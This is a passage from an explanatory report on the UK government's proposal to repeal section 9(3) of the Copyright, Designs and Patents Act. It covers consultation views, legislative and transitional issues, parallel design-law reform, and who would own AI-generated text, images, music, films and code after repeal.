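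Respondents also claimed that AI output was flooding the market and reducing demand for human work. The flooding is real in music, where the streaming service Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. Yet these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The figures show that a huge number of uploads can attract a small audience. They do not prove that listeners would avoid AI tracks everywhere, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share of streams.

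Repeal would probably do little to stop these uploads. A person who uploads an AI track would still have copyright in the recording. People who use fake streams to collect royalties are unlikely to care who owns the underlying melody. Deezer deals with the problem more directly by labelling the tracks and not recommending them.

For pictures and text, repeal could increase the competition that humans face from AI output, although some respondents thought it would end that competition. Without copyright, the output would still exist, and anyone could use it free of charge. A magazine that now pays an illustrator could take a suitable AI picture from a rival's website without asking.

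Human creators would gain where the customer wants exclusive rights. Suppose a games studio wants to put a character on T-shirts and stop others from copying it. After repeal, the studio could not get copyright in a drawing generated from a short prompt, but it could in one made by a human illustrator. It would then have a new reason to hire an illustrator, or at least to have one rework the AI's version. A café that only wants a picture for its menu would have no such reason. The overall gain for human creators depends on how many customers are like the studio, which the consultation did not establish.

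Repeal would also reduce artists' risk of infringing copyright in AI output. The IPO worried that small creative businesses might lack the resources to get permission to use AI-generated works. A designer who finds a generated pattern online, for example, may not know whether anyone owns it. After repeal, she could use it if she were sure that no person had contributed enough creativity to be its author.

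### Would the law be clearer?

When asked whether the law on computer-generated works would benefit from greater clarity, 87% of those who answered said yes. Many of them used the answer to repeat that they wanted the protection removed, so the figure does not measure support for keeping a clearer version. A creative industries trade body said that if the government kept section 9(3), it would have to consider how the rule fits with the Berne Convention and TRIPS, international agreements that cover copyright.

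The IPO thought that removing the protection could provide the most legal certainty, and that small businesses would gain most because they can least afford lawyers. Repeal would end the long-running arguments over how a work with no human author can be original and who made the necessary arrangements for it.

But repeal would also make another uncertain boundary more important, the one between a person's creative expression and an AI's. If section 9(3) works as Parliament intended, a picture now has some copyright whichever of them supplied the expression. After repeal, it would have copyright only if a person had supplied it. A designer who generated an image and then adjusted its colours would need to know whether that was enough for copyright.

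Repeal would also give people a stronger reason to lie about authorship, because a false claim could make a picture that anyone may copy appear to be protected for the claimant's life plus 70 years. In 2021 the government considered the risk that someone might pass off AI output as their own work to get the longer term of ordinary copyright. It thought that existing law, such as the offence of making false representations under the Fraud Act 2006, could deal with this. In 2024 the government acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell whether AI generated a work.

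Clarifying section 9(3) would avoid some of this, since both kinds of picture would keep some protection. It would also strengthen the right, and the IPO warned that if more people then used it, human creators might face more competition and small businesses might need more permissions. Legal certainty is therefore a reason to act on section 9(3), but it does not settle whether to clarify or remove it.

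### A smaller right

Some respondents proposed turning section 9(3) into an entrepreneurial right, like copyright in a sound recording. It would protect a particular file or other fixed version of the output. If Aisha's fox asleep in a wheelbarrow had this protection, another garden centre could not copy the image for its own poster, but it could generate its own image of a fox in a wheelbarrow. The right would avoid the contradiction over originality, as would the producer's right that lobbyists wanted in the 1980s.

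Others wanted a shorter term, with or without this change. They generally suggested between two and ten years, to reflect how little effort an AI output takes. With a five-year term counted the same way as the present one, protection for a picture generated in 2026 would end in 2031 instead of 2076.

A short producer's right is the most attractive alternative to repeal. It would give the company that tested 10,000 designs some time to profit from the best one, and the public would soon be free to use it. If the right proved useless, it would do the public much less harm than the present one, so it should need less evidence in its favour. But it would still cover every picture made from a one-line prompt. Parliament could prevent that by also requiring substantial investment, though courts would then have to decide how much was substantial.

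The government had shown interest in this idea in March 2021, when it promised to consult on a right whose scope and duration would reflect investment. Five years later it recorded the suggestions but did not explain why it preferred removal. It probably did so because even a small right needs some evidence of benefit to justify it, and respondents had supplied very little.

Many creators instead proposed a share of the rights in AI output, or of the money it earns, when a model has learned from their work. Rights in an output can be shared only if they exist, so this proposal conflicts with the wish to remove section 9(3). It would also be hard to administer, because developers train image models on billions of pictures and there is usually no simple way to work out which artists deserve payment for a particular image. An academic research centre suggested requiring creators and developers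 to disclose their use of AI, and others suggested making protection depend on disclosing which works had gone into the output.

The most popular reform was to exclude wholly AI-generated output from copyright while protecting AI-assisted works. As the government pointed out, removing section 9(3) would have essentially this effect.

### What the March 2026 report commits the government to

The government will keep monitoring section 9(3) but proposes to remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value". This could mean either "because there is no evidence" or "if no evidence appears". On the first reading, the government has already decided, and monitoring will merely continue until Parliament changes the law. That reading fits the history well. In its 2024 consultation, the government said it would prefer removal if too little evidence emerged. It then found "minimal evidence"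 that anyone uses the protection or that it has a significant economic effect, and considered that condition met.

On the second reading, the decision depends on what the monitoring finds. This reading is slightly more natural, because there would be little point in monitoring the "ongoing value" of a right whose removal was already settled. It also explains why the proposal has no date, and it fits the caution elsewhere in the document, which says that the government will not reform copyright until it is confident that the changes will meet its objectives. Under either reading, section 9(3) will be repealed if nobody produces new evidence and the government follows its proposal.

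Lawyers described the conclusion with different degrees of confidence. Chambers' *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK* described "a clear policy direction", and Harbottle & Lewis' *UK Government holds off on immediate AI Copyright reform* said the protection was likely to go. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) also called removal likely, but added that the government had deferred the decision while it monitored the provision. Berry and Huang, writing for the law firm Linklaters, said the government had signalled that it would remove the protection unless evidence justified keeping it.

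Others gave more weight to the delay. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* called the conclusion "less than definite". Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) found no concrete policy decisions in the document and expected the government to gather more information on computer-generated works. These accounts can be reconciled, because the first group describes the direction of policy and the second points out that the government has not committed to it.

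For academic critics of section 9(3), the government's reason for proposing repeal matters as much as how firmly it is committed to it. Goold and the article *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* had both criticised the provision before the March 2026 report, largely as incoherent. Evidence that businesses use section 9(3) would not answer that objection, since people can rely on an incoherent provision, but it could persuade the government to keep the protection. If monitoring did uncover a valuable use, ministers would again face the contradiction they had hoped to remove, and clarifying the law would become more sensible than repealing it.

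The government has not explained how it will monitor a right that nobody registers. The impact assessment mentions a survey of AI adoption that will cover how copyright affects businesses' use of AI. The survey could usefully ask whether firms want exclusive rights in their outputs and what they would do without them, but the government has not said it will include these questions.

The government has also not estimated what removal would cost. The 2024 options paper included a detailed table of expected effects for AI training but none for computer-generated works, and described the effects of removal as difficult to quantify. The March 2026 impact assessment covers only the four options for AI training and does not put a monetary value on any of them. The government has therefore proposed removing the right without publishing an estimate of how many people own such rights, what the rights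 are worth or what anyone would gain from their removal.

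## From proposal to law: the amendments needed and progress by December 2026

The UK Government said its preferred option was to remove the protection that section 9(3) provides. It did not discuss which other parts of the CDPA would have to change, whether Parliament would need to pass an Act, or what would happen to works already protected.

Repeal would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. Ministers can amend a statute by regulations only if an Act gives them the power. Until Brexit they had a wide power to carry out EU directives, and they used it to rewrite large parts of the CDPA, for example by making film directors authors in 1996. That power has gone, and no directive required the UK to repeal section 9(3) anyway. The CDPA lets ministers adjust some details by order, but none of those powers appears to cover removing a whole category of protected works. The Data (Use and Access)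 Act 2025, which led to the March 2026 report, did not empower ministers to change copyright law.

Parliament could repeal section 9(3) through a clause in a bill that is not mainly about copyright. In 2013 it repealed section 52 of the CDPA, which had cut copyright in mass-produced artistic works to 25 years, through one section of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act. That Act also dealt with competition and employment law.

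### The provisions that would have to change

Several provisions in the copyright part of the CDPA depend on the idea of a computer-generated work.

| Provision | What it does now | What Parliament would need to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9(3) | Provides the deemed author | Removing it is the government's proposal |
| Section 12(7) | Sets the 50-year term | Older works may still need it |
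| Section 79(2)(c) | Excludes the right to be identified | It also affects films |
| Section 81(2) | Excludes the right to object to derogatory treatment | It also affects films |
| Section 178 | Defines "computer-generated" | It must stay while any other provision uses the term |
| Section 179 | Lists the term in an index | It should go only if the definition does |

Deleting all of them would be tidy but would affect films. The two moral-rights exclusions apply to "any computer-generated work", including films, which would keep their copyright after repeal. Without the exclusions, the director of a computer-generated film, if it had one, could gain moral rights that the present law denies. The government has not proposed this.

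### If Parliament deletes only section 9(3)

Suppose Parliament deletes section 9(3) and changes nothing else. The café owner then generates a new lighthouse picture from a one-line prompt. She expressed no creative choices, so she is not the picture's author under section 9(1), and without an author the picture has no first owner.

The picture would also have to qualify for UK protection through a connection with the UK or another country whose works the UK protects. Under section 154, the author can provide this connection, for example by being a British citizen, a UK resident or a company formed in the UK. The deemed author can do this today, but nobody could if section 9(3) were deleted.

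A work can also qualify for copyright under section 155, based on where it was first published. If the café owner first sold prints of her picture in the UK, it could qualify without an author. But the picture would still have to be original, and she could not license a copyright with no first owner or sue anyone for infringing it.

Deleting section 9(3) alone would therefore probably be enough to end protection for ordinary users, but a well-advised company might still try to exploit the remaining provisions. Section 178 requires only that a computer-generated work have no *human* author, and a company is a legal person but not a human. A company that ran an image generator could claim that it created the pictures itself and was therefore their author under section 9(1). It could add that section 12(7) would still give such works a 50-year term, and that this term would be pointless for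 new works if none could have copyright.

This argument is weak. The CDPA accepts companies as authors mainly because they can produce sound recordings and other entrepreneurial works, and the company would still have to show that each picture was its own intellectual creation. But judges try to give every provision some effect, so leaving section 12(7) as it is would help the company a little.

The Crown might have a better argument for owning copyright in computer-generated works after section 9(3) is deleted. Under section 163, a work that a civil servant makes in the course of their duties qualifies for copyright without meeting the usual conditions, and the Crown is its first owner. Neither rule requires the work to have an author, so a government weather map might still have an owner. However, the map would have to be original, and an opponent could argue that a computer made it, not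 a civil servant.

Parliament could close these gaps by stating that no copyright subsists in a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. It would then have to keep the definition of "computer-generated" in section 178, because the new rule would depend on it.

### Works that already have copyright

If section 9(3) protects the lighthouse picture that the café owner generated in 2026, her copyright lasts until the end of 2076. Parliament could let it run its full term, end it on the day of repeal, or set an expiry date between the two.

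If the new Act did not address existing works, they would probably keep their protection. Under section 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978, repealing a provision does not affect rights already acquired under it, unless the new Act shows a contrary intention. Copyright arises when someone makes a work, so the café owner could argue that she acquired hers in 2026.

The old limits on protection would also have to keep applying to those older works. If Parliament kept the deemed author for them but deleted section 12(7), an owner might claim the ordinary term of life plus 70 years. Section 16 should defeat that claim too, but clear wording in the new Act would prevent a dispute. If repeal took effect during 2028, the 50-year rule would have to remain in force until the end of 2078 for pictures made earlier that year.

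Past reforms have usually protected existing works. When the CDPA replaced the 1956 Act, its first schedule left the authorship of older works to be decided by the law in force when they were made, except for moral rights. In 1995, regulations extended the ordinary term to 70 years after the author's death and changed other terms, but let any existing copyright run to its old expiry date if that was later.

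The reform of database copyright is a closer comparison because it made copyright harder to get. On 1 January 1998 the UK adopted the stricter EU originality test for databases, which some compilations could not meet. The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997 let databases made on or before 27 March 1996, the day the EU published its directive, keep their copyright for the rest of its term. Databases made in the 21 months between that date and the start of the new rules did not get this guarantee, though their makers might get the new database right instead.

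A similar early cut-off would suit AI output. If the repeal preserved copyright in everything made before it took effect, someone could generate a million pictures in the final week and claim 50 years of copyright in each. Parliament could prevent this by preserving copyright only in works made before the day the government introduced the bill. Owners would then have to prove when they made their works, which could be difficult without a register.

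Parliament has sometimes shortened existing rights, but has given owners a long time to adjust. Under the 1956 Act, copyright in an unpublished manuscript could last indefinitely. The CDPA ended this, but let copyright in many such manuscripts continue until the end of 2039, 50 years after the end of the year the Act took effect.

#### Would owners be entitled to compensation?

Ending existing copyrights immediately would raise a human rights question. Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, which include intellectual property, as the European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007). A state can take property in the public interest, but it must strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. Taking it without any compensation is usually hard to justify.

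The café owner would have a weak claim. She would first have to show that section 9(3) gave her copyright, which is uncertain because of the conflict over originality. She would also lose very little, since she could keep printing the lighthouse on her menus. A company that had generated and tested 10,000 designs to find one that sold well might be able to show a real loss.

Even if the company won, a UK court could only declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, not strike it down, and Parliament would decide what to do. But courts can quash regulations. In 2015 the High Court quashed regulations that let people make personal copies of music they had bought, because the government's evidence did not support its conclusion that rights holders would suffer only minimal harm. The case depended on an EU rule about compensation, so it would not decide a dispute over section 9(3), but it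 shows the danger of weakening a right by regulation without good evidence of the harm.

Repealing section 9(3) only for future works would avoid most of this, because the Convention does not guarantee anyone the chance to acquire new property. It is also the approach closest to past practice. But protected and unprotected AI pictures would coexist for about 50 years, and a person who found one online might be unable to tell which kind it was.

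### The parallel proposal for designs

UK design law has a rule very similar to section 9(3). Design rights protect the appearance of a product, such as the shape of a plant pot. If a computer generates a design with no human author, the law gives the rights to the person who made the necessary arrangements. This rule is in the Registered Designs Act 1949 for registered designs, and in another part of the CDPA for the main unregistered right.

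In September 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on designs that proposed, among other things, removing protection for computer-generated designs. Out-Law News' *UK reconsiders computer-generated designs protections* explains that this protection covers both registered and unregistered designs, and that the government accepted it could apply to generative AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *Major UK Intellectual Property Office consultation*, the government preferred removal because people had made little use of the provisions and rapid progress in AI might call for a new approach. It had also preferred removal in its copyright consultation.

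The legal case for removal is weaker for registered designs than for copyright. A registered design must be new and have "individual character", meaning that it gives a clearly different overall impression from earlier designs. A computer's output can meet both conditions, so registered designs do not raise the contradiction over originality found in section 9(3). The case for removing their protection therefore depends more on whether anyone benefits from it.

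The government published its response on 4 November 2026. Young (2026) reports in *Registered design disputes to get small claims court route for first time* that the Intellectual Property Office will gain powers to check whether a design is new and has individual character before registering it. Owners of registered designs will be able to use a small claims court, where compensation is capped at £10,000, and designers will be able to keep a design secret for up to 30 months after applying. The government also plans to clarify that registration can protect animated designs, and to simplify the rules on unregistered designs.

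None of these measures shows what the government decided about computer-generated designs. Owners and users of such designs would need to check the official response for that decision, which matters for copyright either way.

If the government confirmed that it would remove protection for computer-generated designs, its policies on designs and copyright would be consistent. The bill would have to amend the CDPA, so ministers could sensibly use it to repeal section 9(3) as well, provided its scope was broad enough to include copyright.

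If the government repealed section 9(3) but kept the protection for computer-generated designs, a wallpaper company that generated a pattern from a one-line prompt would have no copyright in it. The company might still register the pattern as a design and stop competitors from using it for up to 25 years. The government could defend the difference, because the company would have to apply, pay a fee and pass the new checks. But the government would still need to explain why, when both protections were so little used, that was a reason to remove only one.

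Deciding to collect more evidence first would be closer to the government's promise to keep monitoring section 9(3), and would make it harder to justify repealing the copyright rule without similar research.

The designs response also gives some idea of what a doubtful right can cost other people. According to Young, the government found that some applicants register designs they did not create, then ask online marketplaces to take down competitors' products. Affected businesses said that resolving this had cost them from £10,000 to over £50,000. These figures are not about AI, but someone with a weak claim under section 9(3) could use the same tactic without registering anything.

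Gowling WLG's *Your step by step guide to the UK's important design law consultation*, written before the consultation closed in November 2025, forecast a designs bill in late 2026 or early 2027 and changes to the law later in 2027. A year later the government committed only to legislating "when parliamentary time allows".

### Progress on the copyright proposal

No bill to repeal section 9(3) appears to have reached Parliament by December 2026, and the government does not appear to have started a new survey or consultation on computer-generated works. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the March 2026 report "essentially a pause and reset", because the government had decided not to change copyright law yet.

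Parliament has focused mostly on AI training. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged ministers to rule out reforms that would remove the incentive to license works for training, as Mondaq notes. The committee published the government's reply in May, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the departments that deal with AI and copyright. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out how he divided the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the Intellectual Property Office. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. Burnham also appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first Cabinet-level minister for AI. World IP Review's *No mention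 of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reports that the appointment left out intellectual property, which led to new calls for stronger representation in government.

A month later the government confirmed Chris McDonald as the minister for intellectual property, in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The UK government's *New Minister with responsibility for IP* (2026) quotes the head of the Intellectual Property Office as saying he looked forward to working for McDonald. Since that office ran the earlier reviews of section 9(3), a repeal would most naturally be McDonald's responsibility. But other departments now handle AI strategy and the creative industries, and their ministers would probably want a say.

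The Commons committee chair, Caroline Dinenage, was also unsure which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and she asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, in her letter of 13 October. The culture department had said it would work with other departments, but she told Murray it was still unclear which one was leading. She asked for an answer by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December.

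Her other questions suggest that repealing section 9(3) is not a high priority for the government. In the House of Commons letter, she asks when the government will open its consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance), which it had planned for the summer. She also asks whether an interim report on labelling AI content will still appear in the autumn. The government set dates for those projects, and at least one of them is late. It has never set a date for repealing section 9(3).

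## Who would own AI outputs after repeal

Most ownership disputes after repeal would depend on whether a person had made enough creative choices to be the output's author. If nobody had, the text, picture or tune would have no owner.

No British court has decided how much creative choice a person using generative AI must make to get copyright in the output. Chambers says that outputs "without sufficient human effort and skill" would go unprotected, but effort alone has not been enough for copyright since *THJ*. A person could spend a week running the same prompt, for example, without making a creative choice that shows in the picture.

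### How much human choice is enough?

The best guide is a group of older cases in which one person relied on another to write or draw. In the 1930s the jockey Steve Donoghue told a journalist about his racing career, and the journalist turned the stories into newspaper articles. The High Court held in 1938 that the journalist was the author, because Donoghue had not supplied the words. By contrast, someone who dictates a letter to a secretary is its author, as A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024) explains.

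Giving detailed instructions can also make someone an author. In *Cala Homes v Alfred McAlpine Homes* (1995), a housebuilder's design director told draftsmen in detail which features to put in their plans. The judge held that he was a joint author of the drawings, although he had not drawn them.

A short prompt is much closer to Donoghue's stories than to the design director's instructions. A&O Shearman compares a user who types "write me a short story about a fairy" to someone who gives a novelist the broad outline of a plot. Ten painters asked for "a sheep on a hill eating a daisy" would produce ten different paintings, and each painter would own the copyright in their own. The person asking could be the author only if they specified the layout, composition and style so closely that the painter became, in effect, an extension of their hand.

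A long prompt is more likely than a short one to give the user copyright in the output, especially if the output is text. Suppose a user writes a 600-word prompt that includes dialogue, and the model keeps most of those lines in its story. The prompt is a literary work, so anyone who copies the lines from the story is copying the user's writing. A user who generates a picture can't rely on copyright in the prompt in this way. The law firm Taylor Wessing says opinion is divided on whether a creative, detailed and specific prompt gives the user ordinary copyright in the output.

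#### Repeated prompting and selection

According to a High Court judgment, the image model Stable Diffusion learns a probability distribution from its training data, then samples from that distribution to make a picture. Someone who runs a prompt 100 times and keeps the best result has therefore chosen among 100 samples, but has not decided what any of them looks like.

Follow-up prompts can strengthen a user's claim to authorship. A user who gets the system to lower the sun, move the wheelbarrow to the left and give the fox a torn ear has decided how parts of the picture look. These choices resemble those of the photographer in *Painer* and the design director in *Cala*. A British court could accept them as authorship, though the US Copyright Office probably would not.

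The Munich court that refused copyright in AI-made logos took a stricter view. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* reports that the judges found the AI's technical contribution outweighed the claimant's creative choices. Comparing the two is not very helpful, because a simple portrait photograph can be original even though the camera does nearly all the technical work. It makes more sense to ask whether the person's choices are visible in the result. In *Mio/konektra* (2025), a case about furniture, the European Court told judges to look for creative choices in the object itself. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, but Dickens, in *Copyright in photographs*, expects it to be persuasive.

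Choosing and arranging several outputs is a safer basis for claiming copyright than choosing one. The CDPA protects a database if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. The compiler of a catalogue of 400 AI-generated garden designs might therefore stop a rival from reproducing the catalogue, but not from using one of the designs.

#### Editing

Taylor Wessing thinks that human edits to an AI output should be protected by ordinary copyright unless they are banal. Rewriting a report's argument would qualify, but correcting its spelling would not. The firm is less sure that the editor could enforce copyright in the whole work. Under UK law, copying part of a work infringes only if that part expresses the author's own creation, so a rival could probably use paragraphs the editor had not changed. But copying as few as 11 words can infringe, so copying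 any page of a thoroughly edited report would be risky.

A person can also be an author while contributing only a little of the work. In 2021 the High Court awarded an opera singer a 20% share of the copyright in the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, which her former partner had written with the help of her ideas and comments. If she had made the same contribution to a script generated by an AI system, she would presumably have owned all of the copyright, because there would have been no other human author. But the copyright would have covered only the parts that expressed her choices.

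#### Proving the contribution

Anyone who sues for infringement has to prove that copyright exists and that they own it. Taylor Wessing advises businesses to save their prompts, take screenshots of successive versions and log what people contributed, partly because courts may come to presume that AI was involved. The law currently presumes that the person named as the author on published copies is the author, unless someone proves otherwise. As AI use becomes routine, rivals will find it easier to challenge that presumption.

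The most useful evidence is the raw output alongside the edited version, because the difference between them is what the person contributed. A prompt log can also weaken its owner's claim to copyright. If it shows a one-line request and a download ten seconds later, it is good evidence that no human made the picture, and the other side in a lawsuit can usually insist on seeing it.

### Five works made in 2027

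Suppose that British people and companies make the following works in 2027 and publish them the same year, except for the software, which the company keeps on its own servers:

- **A market report.** Aisha asks a chatbot, in one line, which houseplants sell best in winter. Her employer publishes the answer as a booklet.
- **An edited image.** Mei, a freelance illustrator, generates a picture of a heron in a marsh, then repaints the bird and leaves the reeds alone.
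- **A song.** Tom writes the lyrics. An AI tool composes the tune and produces the recording, including the vocals.
- **A short film.** Priya writes the script and plans each shot. AI generates the pictures, voices and music.
- **Payroll software.** A company's engineers write a tenth of the code by hand, and AI agents write the rest.

The table assumes that all the human authors die in 2070 and that section 9(3) works as Parliament intended. Each copyright lasts until the end of the year shown.

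| Work | Part | Author today | Owner today | Expiry today | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Text | Aisha or her employer (deemed) | Employer | 2077 | No author, owner or copyright |
| Report | Printed layout | Employer, as publisher | Employer | 2052 | No change |
| Image | Raw output | Mei (deemed) | Mei | 2077 | No author, owner or copyright |
| Image | Edited picture | Mei | Mei | 2140 | No change |
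| Song | Lyrics | Tom | Tom | 2140 | No change |
| Song | Tune | Tom (deemed) | Tom | 2077 | No author, owner or copyright |
| Song | Recording | Tom, as producer | Tom | 2097 | No change |
| Film | Script | Priya | Priya | 2140 | No change |
| Film | Film itself | Priya, as producer and director | Priya | 2140 | No change |
| Film | Music | Priya (deemed) | Priya | 2077 | No author, owner or copyright |
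| Software | Engineers' code | The engineers | Company | 2140 | No change |
| Software | Agents' code | An engineer or the company (deemed) | Company | 2077 | No author, owner or copyright |

#### The report and the image

After repeal, another garden centre could reprint the whole text of Aisha's report under its own name, as long as it did not scan the printed pages.

The database right might protect the figures in a more expensive report. Under *The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997*, the right belongs to whoever took the initiative in obtaining, checking or presenting the data and bore the financial risk. If the employer had paid to collect and check sales figures from 200 shops, it could stop rivals from extracting a substantial part of them until the end of 2042. But the European Court held in 2004 that money spent on creating data does not count, so figures that a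 model made up would not qualify. The right would not cover the report's prose.

Mei would keep the copyright in her edited heron, but she could lose protection for the parts she left unchanged. The raw output is a separate picture with no human author, so today section 9(3) may protect it in its own right. A rival who copied only the reeds, which she did not edit, would be copying part of that earlier picture. After repeal, anyone could use the reeds. The government is right that AI-assisted works would keep their copyright, but some of them would lose this extra protection for the parts that AI made.

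If Mei had only brightened the colours, her edited picture would have copyright until 2077 today and none after repeal.

#### The song

Tom's recording would keep its copyright after repeal. Under section 13A of the CDPA, how long the copyright lasted would depend on whether and when he released the recording. If he never released it or played it in public, the copyright would end in 2077 instead of 2097. If he first released it in 2077, the copyright would last until 2147.

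The recording right would not protect the tune, so an advertising agency could hire a pianist to play it without paying Tom. The agency could also use an AI tool to make a new version, although uploading his recording to the tool would involve copying it. Anyone who sang his lyrics would still need his permission.

Tom could reduce the loss by working on the music himself. CopyrightUser's *The Eight Categories* explains that an arrangement of a song can have its own copyright, separate from the music and the recording. If he wrote original string quartet parts around the AI's tune, he would own those parts, and a rival could copy only the tune without his permission.

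Repeal would not end arguments about who made "the arrangements necessary", because the CDPA uses the same test to identify the producer of a sound recording. Taylor Wessing thinks the AI developer might be the one who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work when the user's prompt is not very detailed, and a developer could make the same argument about a recording. Section 11 of the CDPA gives employers the copyright in films and in literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that their employees make, but it does not mention sound recordings. A company whose employee generates a recording of a jingle would therefore have to show that the company itself was the producer, or get the rights by contract.

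#### The film

Under section 13B of the CDPA, the length of a film's copyright depends on when its director, writers and composer die. Priya wrote the script, so her film stays in copyright until 2140 even though AI generated every frame.

Repeal might shorten the copyright in some films. If an AI agent wrote the script from Priya's one-line prompt, section 9(3) would currently treat her as its author, and she could argue that the film's copyright lasts until 70 years after her death. After repeal, the script would have no author, and if nobody had filled the other roles, the film's copyright would end in 2077. Her argument relies entirely on the Act's wording, and a court might think that Parliament meant only human writers.

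Film copyright does not stop anyone from reshooting the same scenes. In the 1990s a director complained that a Guinness advertisement had imitated the jerky editing of his short film about a dancing man. The High Court held in *Norowzian v Arks* (1998) that the advertisement had not infringed the copyright in his film, because its makers had shot their own footage. A rival could therefore remake an AI-generated film scene by scene unless a person owned the copyright in the script or the designs. Priya is protected from such a remake by the copyright in her script.

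Film copyright covers individual frames. After repeal, someone selling an AI-generated picture might therefore add drifting mist and publish it only as a two-second video. Film copyright could then protect the picture, as long as the seller never released it as a still. A court might not accept this, and even if it did, the method would be awkward for uses that need a still image, such as illustrating a menu.

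### Code that AI agents write

Repeal would probably matter most for software. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, notes that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024, and about 80% of OpenAI's. By one estimate, the share across the industry is about half. According to the UK government's *AI and Copyright Impact Assessment*, software and computer services, including AI developers, contributed £62 billion to the UK economy in 2024, or 42% of the creative industries' total. Not all of this depends on copyright, but repeal would expose a large sector to an uncertain rule.

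#### Which parts have a human author?

It is harder to become the author of code by prompting than to become the author of a picture that way. An engineer who asks for a function that calculates holiday pay describes what the code should do, and copyright does not protect what a program does. The courts confirmed this in *SAS Institute v World Programming*, where a company had written its own software to do the same job as a competitor's. An engineer who writes a very precise specification can therefore still leave nearly all the expression to the agent. Reviewing and approving the agent's code adds no expression either.

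Engineers have a better claim when they design how a program works internally. The CDPA protects preparatory design material for a computer program as a literary work, so an engineer has copyright in a document they write that sets out the program's modules and how they exchange data. Code that follows that document closely may reproduce part of the engineer's own creation.

Copyright in older code written by people can also help protect AI output based on it. If AI agents translate a program that people wrote in 2015 into a newer programming language, the result is an adaptation of the original, and copying it may infringe the original's copyright. This protection weakens as agents replace the old design with their own.

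The payroll company might struggle to tell its engineers' code from its agents' code. Software teams keep a history of every change and who submitted it, but an engineer who submits an agent's code may appear in that history as its author. The company would need to label agents' work at the time, because identifying it years later could be very expensive.

#### What a rival could copy

A rival would first need to get the code. The payroll company runs its software on its own servers, so customers never receive a copy. But a games studio gives every player a copy of the program, and a website sends some of its code to every visitor's browser.

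After repeal, a rival that lawfully obtained code written by AI agents could copy it, sell it or build on it. Copying a whole program would usually still infringe copyright, because it would include the parts that people wrote. But if engineers had written a tenth of the program, the rival could have its own agents write replacements for that tenth and keep the rest. It might first need to find out which parts the engineers wrote, which gives companies a reason to keep any labels identifying those parts private.

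Copyright is already becoming less effective at stopping competitors from reproducing software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses ArtCraft, a set of open-source programs that imitate seven of Adobe's creative applications. A developer reportedly built them with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model released just over two weeks earlier. The developer says he worked from public specifications and observed how Adobe's programs behave, without copying their code. Nobody outside the project has established how much Claude wrote or whether the developer followed the process he describes. If he did, copyright in Adobe's code would not have stopped him, whether a person or an AI had written that code. Repeal would remove a protection that AI agents can increasingly work around, although copying code will remain cheaper and more reliable than recreating it.

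#### Licences and open source

A software licence gives someone permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If agent-written code has no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy it, and the licence works only as a contract. The developer could sue a customer who broke the licence terms, but usually not someone who got a copy from that customer.

Open-source projects would be more exposed, because they publish their code and often have no signed contract with the people who use it. Many rely on copyleft, a licence condition that lets anyone modify and share a program as long as they pass on the same freedoms. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from a European free software charity, explains that nobody can impose licence terms, including copyleft, on software that has no copyright. A company could take agent-written modules from a copyleft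 project, improve them and sell the result without publishing its changes.

Projects with permissive licences would lose much less, because those licences already allow this and mainly require users to keep a copyright notice. ArtCraft's own licence would have the same problem for any parts where Claude, not the developer, made the creative choices.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) treats the UK and Ireland as outliers on authorship. For a copyleft project that uses AI agents, section 9(3) may be the best argument that its licence terms apply to all of its code, but only for copying in the UK. Most projects have users worldwide, so they already have to plan for countries where they can't make this argument.

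#### Selling a software company

When someone buys a software company, their lawyers check that the company owns its code. *Invisible Clause* (Goyal, 2026) describes buyers' lawyers in India checking a start-up's employment agreements, consultant contracts and development agreements, which are meant to show that everyone who wrote the code has passed their rights to the company. If an AI agent wrote the code, there might be no copyright to pass on, even if all the documents are in order.

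Sellers usually promise that they own all the intellectual property in their software. After repeal, a company whose AI agents wrote most of its code could not safely promise this. A buyer might ask for a list of the parts that people wrote, or for a lower price. The buyer would also prefer to acquire the whole company, including its trade secrets, contracts and staff, because the code alone would give it few rights to enforce against others.

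The price might not fall far, because the payroll company's value comes largely from its customers, data and staff, which a competitor who obtained the code would still lack. A small developer who sells a single downloadable app has much less of value besides its code.

If section 9(3) were repealed without a replacement rule, nobody would own code that agents write from a one-line prompt. Ownership would be uncertain for code that engineers had specified, reviewed and partly rewritten, which probably describes most commercial software. Proskauer's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the technology lawyer Oliver Howley, argues that such a repeal "leaves the ownership question more open in practice", but this is true only of the second kind of code.

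Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are already documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

### Substitutes for copyright

Businesses that lost copyright would have several other ways to control their outputs, but each would leave gaps.

#### Service terms and contracts

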